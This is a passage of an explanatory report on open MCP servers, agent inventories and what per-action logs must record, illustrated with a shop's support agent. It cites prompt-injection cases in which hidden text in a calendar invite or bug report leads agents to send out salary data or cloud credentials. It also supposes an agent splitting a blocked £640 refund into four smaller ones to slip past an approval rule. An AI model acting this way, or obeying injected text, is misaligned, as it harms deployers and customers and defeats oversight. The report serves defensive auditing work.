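The scans found many demonstrations but provide little evidence of how many become services. Most open servers sampled by Zhou and colleagues were tests, and many of the servers Padilla found disappeared within days. After three days, 9 of Padilla's 41 highest-risk servers (22%) had gone, compared with 42% of all servers. Padilla thinks people use the highest-risk servers in work close to production. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and nobody asked the owners how they used the servers.

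### Who builds agents, and who is responsible for closing them

Many builders have no security team. Most of the servers in which Padilla reported flaws belonged to individual developers, and many had no published security contact. Some developers fixed the problem within a day, while others had abandoned the code but left the server running. Inside companies, the builder may be an employee using Copilot Studio or someone like Marta, whom nobody asked to have the shop's agent checked.

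Inexperience is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the main cause, popular projects with many users and contributors should be much safer, but the difference is fairly small. Before correcting for false alarms, Kraishan found a serious weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% of all servers. However, popularity is only a rough guide to expertise, and a larger project also has more code in which to find a flaw.

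Responsibility for authentication also passes from one organisation to the next. Under the MCP specification, the server's developer decides whether to support authentication. The developer may use a framework that makes it optional, then publish the server for others to install. A hosting platform runs what its customer uploads. The deployer comes last and often knows least about how the software works, but has to notice that nobody has turned authentication on.

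Protocol designers, framework developers and deployers each have some reason to leave the decision about access to somebody else. Protocol designers can't know which login system a company uses, and framework developers can't know whether a server will hold public documents or medical records. Google, AWS and Microsoft likewise put much of the responsibility on deployers in the cases described earlier. But a deployer may reasonably assume that a finished product is ready to use. Marr found servers whose owners had clearly thought the servers were internal, which suggests that at least some deployers never knew they had a decision to make.

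### The argument for open defaults

Developers don't leave authentication off only through carelessness. A reasonable argument for doing it goes like this:

1. People should be able to try a tool within minutes, and setting up a login discourages them.
2. Most people first run the tool on their own machine, where nobody else can reach it.
3. Deployers know their own networks and data, so they should decide what protection they need.
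4. Developers should therefore ship the tool open and let deployers add authentication when they need it.

Authentication takes work to set up. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in their announcement of the July 2026 revision that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Someone who wants to test an idea may well give up if they have to configure OAuth first. But a tool can require authentication and still be easy to try. Marr suggests that software should at least generate a reasonable credential during installation. The program could then automatically save the credential in the settings of the application that will use it, so the user would hardly notice.

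Convenience features can also weaken the authentication that people set up, as automatic client registration did. Developers who choose an easy way to start therefore have to check what access it allows, even when it requires a login.

The premise about local use holds when an application starts the server itself and communicates with it through the operating system. It is weaker when the server listens for web requests, even if it accepts them only from the same machine. Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6*, a copy of a security advisory, describes how a malicious website could reach such a server. The site points its domain name to the visitor's computer. The visitor's browser then treats the local server as part of the site and passes the site's requests to it, which lets the site call the agent's tools.

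The first MCP specification required servers to check for this attack, but the protocol's software kit for the Go programming language didn't turn on its protection by default until later.

Even where local use is safe, that justifies leaving out a login only while the server stays local. A developer could enforce this by having the server work without a login on one machine but refuse connections from elsewhere until somebody sets up authentication or explicitly declines it. People who only use the tool locally would be unaffected. Kraishan recommends much the same for MCP frameworks.

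Customer choice is the weakest of these arguments for open defaults, because a secure default also leaves the customer a choice. A company that already has its own login system in front of the server can turn the built-in one off. The default matters mainly to deployers who haven't thought about whether to require a login. An open default gives them a server anyone can use, which they may not discover for months, while a secure one gives them an error message. The customers whose names and addresses were on the open records server were also affected, and they had no say in how its owner configured it.

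A better objection is that people work around security that annoys them. Marta turned off the confirmation prompts within a week. Padilla found servers with predictable or even empty tokens, which did almost nothing to keep strangers out. If every MCP server required a credential, some deployers would probably create one powerful key and give it to everybody. A shared key would still protect a server from strangers with a scanner much better than no key, but the owner would know only which key made a call, not which agent or person.

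Ollama has no built-in authentication and had by far the highest share of open copies among the four products in Intruder's data, which suggests that defaults matter. But different people use these products for different purposes, so the default may not explain the whole gap. A better test would count the open copies of one product before and after its developer changed the default. Mage AI would be a good candidate because it recently turned authentication on for new installations.

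On balance, the argument justifies open defaults for software that only its own user can reach, but not for software that accepts network connections. Requiring a key for networked software takes developers modest extra work, mostly writing code to generate the key and prevent the software from starting without one.

### The comparison with Mirai

Default credentials caused a well-known security problem before AI agents existed. Manufacturers of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers often gave every unit of a model the same username and password. Most owners never changed these logins, and many didn't know they existed. In 2016, malware called Mirai searched the internet for such devices and tried a short list of factory logins on them. Its operators used the infected devices to overload websites and other internet services with traffic until those services stopped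 working.

Padilla compares today's open MCP servers with these devices. In both cases, people could put something online without being asked to decide who could access it, and an attacker could find it automatically. The owners had little reason to look for a problem, because the device or agent seemed to work.

Mirai ran its own code on the home devices it infected, so Padilla can't be quite right that an open MCP server differs by giving an attacker code execution on the machine, where a home device offered only a presence on the network. The more important difference is that an agent may give the attacker access to customer records or a payment account, which makes even a single agent worth attacking. A camera could contribute some traffic to an attack, so Mirai's operators needed a great many of them.

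Mirai mainly harmed the targets of its denial-of-service attacks. The owner of an infected camera might have noticed nothing and had little reason to replace it. Misuse of an agent, however, usually harms the deployer or its customers, so deployers have a stronger motive to fix the problem if they find out about it.

Agents should also be easier to repair than home devices. Manufacturers often had no practical way to update devices already in people's homes, whereas ServiceNow could change the secret on the installations it hosted. But this advantage applies mostly to products that somebody still maintains, and the owner of an abandoned demo may be as hard to reach as the owner of an old camera.

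Attacks on MCP servers would also work differently from Mirai, which could use the same few passwords on huge numbers of similar devices. MCP servers offer different tools, so an attacker can't repeat one command everywhere. But an open server will usually list its tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes, and an attacker could have a language model work out what to do from that list. The variety of servers therefore offers less protection than it first appears. Many of these servers also have no password, so rules written only against factory passwords might not cover them.

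Two widely used data-storage programs, Elasticsearch and Redis, are probably a closer comparison than cameras. Like MCP servers, they were business software that could expose an organisation's own data when somebody put the software online. Padilla notes that both originally accepted network connections without authentication and that fixing this later took a large effort.

The scans of MCP servers measured exposure rather than actual attacks like Mirai. Attackers have exploited open Mage AI installations, but the scans don't show how often strangers use the other open servers. Such use may also be harder to notice than Mirai's flood of traffic. A stranger's few queries a day to an open customer-records server look much like an agent's normal work, and if the server keeps no logs, the owner has no record to check afterwards.

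## What an agent inventory is and why few organisations have one

An agent inventory is a maintained list of the agents an organisation is running, with each one's owner, purpose, credentials and reachable systems. A kitchen equipment shop without one might not know whether its web team ever switched off an agent it tried out in the spring. Somebody has to keep the inventory current, because a spreadsheet from last year will include agents that are gone and leave out newer ones.

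An entry for the shop's support agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What Marta can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Marta, support desk | Know who decides whether the agent stays on |
| Purpose | Answers order queries, refunds up to the price of the order | See that a £640 refund for a £64 kettle was outside its job |
| Version | Product release, model, date of latest instructions | Find other copies with the same fault |
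| Credentials | Payment key (also used by the returns script and the web team's agent), Marta's mailbox login | Revoke the right one and predict what else will stop |
| Reachable tools | Customer records, refunds, email | Work out what the agent could have read or changed |
| Trigger | A message in the support chat window | See who can start it |
| Last run | Tuesday, 09:40 | Tell whether anybody still uses it |
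| Retirement date | None yet, review in March | Know when to remove its access |

The credentials field should identify each key without containing the secret itself, or the inventory becomes a very good thing to steal.

In Help Net Security's video *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor of the security company Orchid proposes a similar list. He adds the agent's effective authority, meaning everything its credentials let it do in practice, which can be much more than its job requires. For example, Marta's mailbox login probably lets the agent read her old mail as well as send new messages.

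### Lists that look like an inventory

Many organisations keep a list of approved AI products, but one product may have no running agents or hundreds, each with different access. Katmor describes a company whose agent helps new employees get started and connects to personnel, payroll and ticketing systems. The company has approved the agent and the software used to build it, but nobody has reviewed the tokens, service accounts and borrowed human accounts the agent uses to connect.

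A list of AI models leaves out even more. Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, examined 3,044 corporate environments. According to Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026), the average company had about three times as many AI components as its model list showed, once Snyk counted things like MCP servers and datasets. Nearly half the companies declared no models in their code because they used AI through outside services and packages.

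A list of accounts misses agents that have no account of their own. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% said their organisation used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% said it let agents operate as a human user, and only 36% said it gave agents a dedicated identity. The figures overlap because organisations often use more than one approach.

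A log records actions, so an agent that hasn't run lately won't appear in recent entries even if its keys still work. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches, including the public MCP registry, where developers publish descriptions of their servers. These descriptions help people find tools, but they don't show a company which ones its staff have installed.

### Registration and discovery

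An organisation can build an inventory by requiring whoever builds or buys an agent to register it before launch. Registration captures facts that are hard to find any other way, such as why the agent exists and when to retire it. It misses changes made after launch and agents whose builders didn't know the rule or ignored it.

US federal agencies are a good test case because the law requires them to keep inventories of their AI "use cases", or applications of AI to a business need. Most of these may not be agents, but the paperwork is similar. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, examined the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had started 43 of its projects before August 2022 but didn't list them internally until 2023 or later. One tool for spotting possible insider threats wasn't listed for more than two and a half years. Changing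 rules explain some of the delay. Other systems were missing altogether, including AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told the auditors they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI, so a registration form would not have helped.

Registration works better if an unregistered agent can't do anything. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends denying access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a milder version on Amazon's AgentCore, where draft and deprecated agents don't appear when one agent searches the registry for another to help it. Hiding an old agent stops new uses of it but doesn't cancel its keys. Denying access works only where something checks the registry. The shop's customer-records server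 checks nothing, so it would answer an unregistered agent like any other caller.

The other way is discovery, which means looking for traces that agents leave. An organisation can search its network traffic for connections to AI services, its accounts for keys and permissions, and its bills for AI charges. Each source has gaps:

- **Traffic.** Many agents run inside online services such as project trackers. Data can pass directly from one cloud service to another without crossing the company's network, as Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) explains in its account of research by Nudge Security, a company that sells discovery tools.
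- **Accounts.** An agent that borrows an employee's login creates no new account. A permission that an employee once gave an AI tool also stays until someone revokes it, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody still uses the tool.
- **Billing.** An agent that comes with an existing subscription, or uses a model on the company's own hardware, may never produce a separate charge.

Agent platforms usually list their own agents, and these lists are an easy place to start an inventory. But IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, a guide for practitioners, points out that each platform's list covers only its own agents. Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms.

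Discovery also rarely reveals what an agent is for. IF4IT recommends labelling entries as automatically collected until a person has reviewed them and assigned an owner. An organisation therefore needs both discovery and registration, and the most useful result is often the difference between the two lists. An unregistered agent found by discovery needs an owner. A registered agent that discovery can't find may no longer exist, or it may be running somewhere nobody has searched.

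### What should count as one entry

The IRS listed a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code as one use in a single inventory entry, because programmers used both in the same work. GAO's auditors wanted two entries because the tools operated independently and could carry different risks.

A reasonable rule for agents is to give an inventory entry to anything the organisation might need to switch off separately. Usually that means one configuration with one owner and one set of credentials. By that rule, GAO was right about the coding tools, though the rule needs some care in harder cases.

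Suppose the support agent starts a helper 300 times a day, each time to read a customer's old orders, report back and stop after two minutes. Giving each helper its own entry would make everything else in the inventory hard to find. The support agent's entry should instead state which helpers it can start and what access they get, and the log should record each helper and which agent started it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that operators can't always see when agents create sub-agents, so the deployer may have to ask the developer or run tests to find out whether an agent does this. A helper needs its own entry if it keeps running after the task or receives a credential that remains valid afterwards.

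This is somewhat at odds with the same guidance's advice to give every agent its own cryptographic identity and refuse any that isn't registered. A helper agent that runs for two minutes can meet that requirement only if software adds and removes its registration automatically. Large deployers may therefore need a fast registry for machines to check and a shorter inventory for people to read.

An agent that serves forty people through one service account should have one entry in the inventory. If each person has connected their own mailbox, one entry is still enough, but it should list forty separate permissions. The company has to cancel one permission when an employee leaves and stop all forty when the agent has a fault.

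Each installation of a coding agent on a laptop should have its own inventory entry. Two hundred developers may run the same approved product, but each copy can inherit its developer's logins, so the copies can reach different systems. Nobody will enter two hundred records by hand and keep the versions current, so the company's laptop management software has to collect most of the fields.

The last case is an agent that nobody has used for months but whose keys still work. Its entry should stay in the inventory until someone has retired it by revoking its credentials and closing its triggers. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents said their organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The security company Token Security commissioned the January 2026 survey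 of 418 IT and security professionals.

Arrakis Security, which sells agent security, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure counts some agents that are still in use as dormant. The 180-day figure is a better estimate of abandonment, although it could still include an agent that prepares annual accounts. An inventory that listed each agent's owner and expected schedule would show which agents had been abandoned.

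Arrakis also found that 22.9% of agents had at least one unsecured trigger. In some cases, anyone who knew a web address could start the agent by sending a request to it. About a quarter of dormant agents had a trigger that an outsider could use in this way, so a stranger could start an agent its owner had forgotten and make it act using its stored credentials. These figures come from agents' settings and run histories, so they are more reliable than opinions. But they describe companies that bought an agent security product, and such companies may have more agents than most or manage them better.

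### What the surveys show

Nobody seems to have measured how many organisations have a complete agent inventory. This would be difficult to measure, because checking that a list is complete requires finding the agents that aren't on it. The available surveys mostly measure what staff know.

1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff in May and June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. Atwell (2026) reports in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* that 33% of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used. Among the developers, 40% gave agents persistent access, which stays in place after the task ends.

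The survey found that agents reached unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and roughly twice as much data as they had approval for. This is its most striking result but also its least reliable, because 71% of respondents said they could not fully see which agents were using credentials, and Atwell concedes that anyone's account of what agents access is a best guess. The 33% figure deserves more weight because people can report quite accurately what they don't know, though a colleague of the person who answered may have known the number.

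The Token Security survey's headline result is that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents. A company can report a previously unknown agent only after finding it, so the other 18% may have excellent inventories or may never have looked. Although 68% of respondents were confident that they could monitor their agents, the survey found that this same group had been discovering agents it didn't know about.

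All three companies gain if customers worry about agents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, has less to gain, though it sells training and certificates. In its 2026 poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 56% didn't know how quickly they could shut down AI after a security incident. The question covered AI in general, so the result is only weak evidence about agents.

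Government audits are the best evidence on whether inventories are complete, because the auditors examined the inventories directly. The US Department of Agriculture's inventory listed 82 operational AI uses. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, 2026), the department's inspector general couldn't verify that the inventory was complete, because the department compiled it only by asking staff once a year. Seventy-three of the 82 uses had no formal authorization to operate and were missing from the department's system for tracking authorizations. In an earlier review of fiscal 2022 inventories, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies.

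These results are a reason for caution about more encouraging figures. For example, the *Research Revisited Survey Summary* (2025) from NASTD, an association of state technology directors, reported that 70% of US states had an inventory of AI applications. If agencies with professional auditors and a legal duty to keep an inventory have incomplete ones, most companies are unlikely to do much better with agents, which employees can create in minutes.

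Few organisations have an inventory partly because maintaining one is nobody's job. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 228 professionals, responsibility for agents' access was split among security, development, engineering and IT teams, and some organisations had no identifiable owner. When 1Password asked who was accountable for an agent's actions, only 24% named the team's or department's leadership, the most common answer, and 5% named the agent itself. Jason Meller of 1Password argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorized the agent's access should be accountable. That person would be a sensible entry in the inventory's owner field, but when an agent uses a default credential, it may be that nobody authorized its access.

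Upkeep also takes staff time, and the benefit is easy to overlook until something goes wrong. An IRS team reviewed each inventory entry for quality until early 2025, when the agency suspended the reviews after staff cuts. Officials accepted partial entries rather than have none. GAO found problems in 62 entries that June.

### What goes wrong without one

After the wrong refund, Marta could cancel the payment key. That would stop the support agent, but also the nightly returns script and possibly the web team's agent. She would find out which programs used the key only when they failed. The same problem is more urgent when an attacker steals a key. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. A company that had recorded its connection to Drift could find the right token immediately,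 while others first had to work out whether they had one.

Unplanned cancellation does damage too. A network administrator in the 1Password survey described a major outage caused by an agent that relied on an expired credential. Nobody knew about it until systems failed, and tracing the cause took a long time.

Finding every copy of a faulty agent is just as hard. If the software company announces that one release sometimes adds a zero to refunds, the shop has to know which of its agents run that release. Marta would update hers, but the web team's agent might be the same product, with the same payment key, and keep making the mistake.

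An inventory also exposes gaps in logs. If a company runs thirteen agents and one has never written a log entry, nobody can discover that agent from the log alone. Someone who compares the log with the inventory will notice the missing name. The agent may not have run, or it may be running without a log. The last-run field can show which, provided its date comes from a source other than the log, such as the agent platform or the payment company.

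## What a per-action log must contain

A per-action log is a stored record with one entry for each tool call, detailed enough to reconstruct the call. Marta could learn from an inventory that the support agent exists and holds the payment key, but she would need a per-action log to find out what the agent did with that key at 18:52 on Monday. An entry that reads "refund tool called, success" records the call but isn't detailed enough, because Marta couldn't work out from it who received the money or how much they received.

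### Records that look like a per-action log

Most agents leave records of some kind, and a deployer can easily mistake one of them for a per-action log. Suppose the support agent did pay the £640, and the shop had kept all of these:

| Record | What it is for | What Marta would learn about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | Showing people the conversation | Somebody asked for a refund, and the agent replied that it had paid one |
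| Application error log | Finding faults in software | Nothing, because the payment went through without an error |
| Debugging trace | Finding slow or faulty steps | Probably the tool and the time, possibly the amount, rarely who approved it |
| Usage or billing meter | Charging for the model | The agent was active on Monday evening, and what that cost |
| Live monitoring | Spotting trouble as it happens | An alert at 18:52 if somebody had set a limit on refunds, otherwise nothing |
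| Per-action log | Reconstructing actions later | The support agent refunded £640 on order 4417 with the shop's key, and nobody approved it |

A transcript is weak evidence because the agent's reply is only the model's description of its action. The agent could have told Owen it had refunded £64 when it had paid £640. Some products also store tool calls in the transcript. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, notes that OpenClaw's log files also record when each tool call starts and ends. If a call appears in the log files but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript.

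The debugging trace comes closest to a per-action log. Developers use "observability" tools to follow a request through the model and its tools, and the resulting traces can be very detailed. But Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) object in *Agent Flight Recorder* that such tools assume one cooperative organisation that writes, reads and can change the log. Such a log can help explain a slow reply, but it is much less useful when a customer disputes what the shop did. A deployer could still turn a trace into a per-action log by adding the missing fields and protecting the entries from later changes.

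Live monitoring can prevent harm, which a log can't, but only harm that somebody anticipated. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats monitoring a running system and investigating an incident as separate parts of oversight. Marta needs to investigate an incident, and a monitor that raised no alert on Monday may have stored nothing.

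### One entry, field by field

Here is what the entry for the refund might look like if the shop had given each of its four support staff a separate login:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 18:52:07 to 18:52:09 | When did it happen? |
| Run | Run 931, call 3 | Which other calls belonged to the same task, and in what order? |
| Agent and version | Support agent, release 4.2, model name, date of instructions | Which software acted? |
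| Person acted for | Owen, logged in to the support chat | Whose request was it? |
| Credential | Payment key no. 2 (a label, not the key) | What access did the agent use? |
| Tool | Refund tool | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Order 4417, £640.00 | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Result | Paid, with the payment company's reference number | What took effect? |
| Approval | Not requested | Did a person agree to it? |
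| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 3, which has no limit on refunds | Did any software check it, and against which rules? |
| Parent action | Call 1, which found order 4417 at £64.00 | What led to it? |

Most of these fields also appear in a list based on a review of 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), and in an illustrative log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Surapani and colleagues also recommend logging the task or instruction behind the call. The harness can store Owen's message once for the whole run instead of repeating it in all four entries.

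With this entry, Marta can see that the agent had already looked up the right price when it asked for ten times as much. She still can't tell where the extra zero came from. Owen may have typed it, which his stored message would show, or the model may have added it. The harness could also be at fault, for example if it makes a mistake converting pounds to pence before it calls the payment company. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues record the call the model proposed separately from the call the software sent. If the model proposed £64.00 and the payment company received £640.00, Marta should report the error to whoever wrote the harness.

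The result field should hold what the payment company returned, not the model's description of it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of coding agents, uses two events per tool call, one before it runs and one after it finishes, joined by a shared identifier. If the harness crashes halfway through a refund, the log will contain the first event without the second, so the shop knows to ask the payment company whether any money moved. A harness that writes only when a call finishes would not record this refund at all.

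Timestamps alone may not give the right order, because two calls can start in the same second and different machines' clocks can disagree. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which converts the logs of several agent frameworks to one format, therefore also gives every action a sequence number.

The log has separate fields for the person and the credential because a valid key doesn't show who wanted the refund. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authenticated-but-unattributed" for a call that carries a valid credential but can't be traced to a human request. They consider it more dangerous than a call with no credential because it looks legitimate.

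Approval and policy decision are also separate fields, since software can allow a call that no person has seen. Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved an action, when, what prompt that person saw, and which version of the rules the software applied. The prompt matters because, if Marta's screen had shown only "Allow refund for order 4417?", her approval wouldn't mean that she had agreed to £640. When no approval was requested, the field should contain "not requested", because an empty field could also mean that the harness failed to record an answer.

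Permissions are among the details that existing logs most often omit. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer record the permissions behind an action. This is probably because software can observe an input directly, whereas somebody has to write code to connect a permission to the call it covers.

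Separate fields also make the log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and tried to find them. A text search for the check that had evaluated a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. Looking up the named field returned only the correct match. The experimenters chose both the failures and the searches, and they compared their format with very plain logs. The gap would probably be smaller against a good commercial tool, but the basic point still holds.

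A complete entry can contain personal data, which makes the log worth stealing. Surapani and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest storing hashes of inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code calculated from content, and it changes if the content changes. Marta can use one to check whether a copy of an email matches what the agent sent, but she can't read the email from it. If an amount were hashed, Marta couldn't compare it with a limit, and a thief could still recover it by hashing every likely amount until one matched. The amount should therefore stay readable, while a hash may be enough for the text of an email if the mail server keeps the original.

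### Five questions and how to measure the answers

Which fields a log must contain depends on what somebody will later want to establish. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and derive five questions from it:

1. What happened?
2. In what context did it happen, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents?
3. Did it comply with the rules?
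4. Who or what was responsible?
5. Can the auditor trust the evidence, or could somebody have altered it unnoticed?

A log can do well on some of these questions and fail on others, so each has its own measures. The first question has two. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions taken that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect that the log preserves, averaged over the logged actions.

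Suppose the support agent made 40 refunds last month and the log has entries for 36 of them. Coverage is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.90. Reconstructing a refund requires six fields: the tool, the time, the amount, the order, the customer who received the money and the payment company's response. If every entry has only the first three, fidelity is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.50.

A deployer needs both figures, because a log that recorded only "tool called" for all 40 refunds would have perfect coverage and be nearly useless. Average fidelity can still mislead. If half the entries had five of the six fields and the other half had one, fidelity would also be 0.50, but Marta could reconstruct many more of the refunds. Nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because it doesn't contain the four missing refunds, so the total of 40 has to come from another source, such as the payment company.

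Suppose the shop has a rule that refunds over £200 need approval. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Checking this rule requires two fields, the amount and the approval. If the log has no approval field, the rule is undecidable for all 36 logged refunds.

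The proof is short. An auditor can decide a rule only if every field the rule requires appears somewhere in the log entries that bear on it. If one required field is missing from all of them, the auditor can't decide the rule, however many entries there are. Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result. But its practical consequences are large, because the same missing field also prevents the auditor from deciding any other rule that mentions approval, such as one for changes to a customer's bank details or for emails to more than fifty people.

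The result is slightly stricter than common sense because the proof assumes that the rule always needs both fields. Marta could clear a £15 refund from the amount alone, since the rule doesn't apply to it. For the £640 refund, she also needs to see the approval. She might find it in another system, such as her email, but then she would be relying on evidence outside the log.

If the shop logged all 40 refunds and added the three missing fields, coverage and fidelity would both reach 1.00, but the rule would still be undecidable, because approval isn't part of a refund's effect and so doesn't count towards fidelity. Nian and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of an organisation's rules that can be decided from the log. If the shop has five rules and three of them mention approval, that share is at most 0.40 without an approval field and could reach 1.00 with one.

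This improvement applies only to future refunds, since nobody can later record an approval the software never stored. A deployer should therefore write down its rules before choosing the log's fields, because it's easy to miss one. Chen and colleagues' sample entry includes the policy's name, version and decision, but has no field for a person's approval. The entry records a harmless file read that needed no approval, but a shop that copied the format for refunds couldn't check whether its £200 rule had been followed.

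The measures of context are the share of a run's phases that the log covers and the amount of activity in the phases it misses. Both matter because a missing phase could contain one step or a thousand. The main measure of responsibility is the share of actions that can be traced through the log back to the person who started them. With one shared chat window, the shop would score zero on this measure, however good the rest of its log was.

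The framework is more convincing as a checklist than as a scoring system. Nian and colleagues don't say how much coverage or fidelity is enough, and they haven't yet completed an audit of a deployed agent. The rules must also be ones a machine can check, such as "Refunds over £200 need approval". The shop probably cares more about a rule like "don't reveal anything that could identify a customer", which a machine can't check.

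### Cases that strain the one-entry rule

#### One command that does ten things

Coding agents often work through a shell, where a single command can run a whole script. If an agent runs a script called "cleanup" that deletes six files, changes two settings, uploads a report and restarts a server, the harness logs one tool call, with the script's name and a code that means it finished without error. This technically satisfies "one entry for each tool call", but nobody could reconstruct the ten effects from that entry.

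Storing the script's text as it was at that moment helps a good deal, because somebody may edit the script the next day. The text still doesn't show which branch the script took or which files matched "everything older than a week". To find that out, the deployer has to record effects from outside the agent. AgentSight, a system by Wang and colleagues, does this with probes in the operating system, which require no changes to the agent. The probes capture little about the agent's task, so somebody has to match each recorded effect to the right tool call.

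The best way to log "cleanup" is probably a parent entry with a child entry for each of its ten actions, recording that action's target and result. If that is too much work, the deployer can replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that deletes a named file. The ordinary log is then enough, because each call does only one thing.

#### A blocked attempt and a retry

In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's attempt to send an email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log that contains only completed actions would show one approved email. An auditor would also need the first version and the reason for the block to tell whether the retry was an honest correction or a way around the policy.

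The same thing could happen with refunds. Suppose the harness blocks the £640 refund because it is over £200 and has no approval, and the agent then makes four refunds of £160. Each one complies with the rule, so someone checking the entries individually would find nothing wrong. But the blocked call followed by four payments adding up to the same amount would look very suspicious. The log therefore needs to include the blocked call with its full arguments and record the same run number for the later calls. The shop also needs a rule about the total refunded on an order, since its current rule covers only single refunds.

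Records of blocked calls have to come from the harness or whatever else blocked them, because the payment company never received the calls. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email, but an independent check denies both calls. The check records the matched rule, the outcome and the untrusted content that influenced the call, so the user can review and challenge the denial. Nothing happened outside the system, so the user's employer would learn of the attack from this record.

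If a log shows no blocked calls, either there were none or the harness doesn't record them. Nian and colleagues leave this kind of ambiguity as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A closing entry for each run with the number of calls allowed, blocked and failed would be a simple way to partly fix this.

#### A read that changes nothing

The log must include reads as well as actions that change something, even though agents read far more than they write. The shop's second complaint on Tuesday was about an email that contained a stranger's address and order history, which the agent most likely got by reading the wrong customer's record. Surapani and colleagues explicitly count reads as tool calls that need authorization.

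A read can expose data even if the agent never sends an email, because its result goes to the model, which another company may be running. The log must therefore record reads, and it must also connect them to what came next. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that summarises bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads a file of cloud credentials and sends it to an attacker. In their scenario nobody notices for days, because coding agents routinely read files and send web requests, so the calls in the log look normal. Their sample entry therefore has a field that shows where a call's output went next.

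For the shop, the entry for each read should at least identify the customer records the agent received. Marta could then see which customers' details the agent had when it wrote the email, and whom to warn. The entry doesn't need the addresses themselves, and a log that stored the full result of every read would gradually become a second copy of the customer database.

### Whether the model's reasoning belongs in the log

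Many models write out reasoning before they propose a tool call, and readers may take this text as the explanation of the action. Sources disagree on whether to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. *Agentic process evidence* also includes reasoning in its session log. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out. They argue that reasoning varies between model providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

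Even if the written reasoning can be kept, experiments are mixed on how much it would prove. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models on pairs of situations that differed in whether a certain file was locked. When the experimenters swapped the written reasoning between the two situations, the model's next command tended to follow the reasoning it had been given, even where this contradicted the history. In that setting, the written reasoning clearly had some influence on the model's commands.

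*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model moving through a simple grid that correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked, then went that way anyway. The paper presents three such cases as illustrations, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Researchers can't easily measure how often agents' stated decisions differ from their actual ones, because the result depends on how the stated decision is identified. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions differed about tenfold between two methods. One searched the reasoning for the last phrase that looked like a decision, and the other had the model mark its decision with an explicit tag.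 An investigator who skims a long reasoning trace for the sentence that "explains" a refund is using something like the phrase search, which is the less reliable method.

The rest of the log has a similar limit. The order lookup entry proves that the agent received the price of £64, but not that the price influenced what it did next. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents may still act when the experimenters withhold the decisive evidence. The paper says its analysis covers observable support for an action, not what the model relied on internally.

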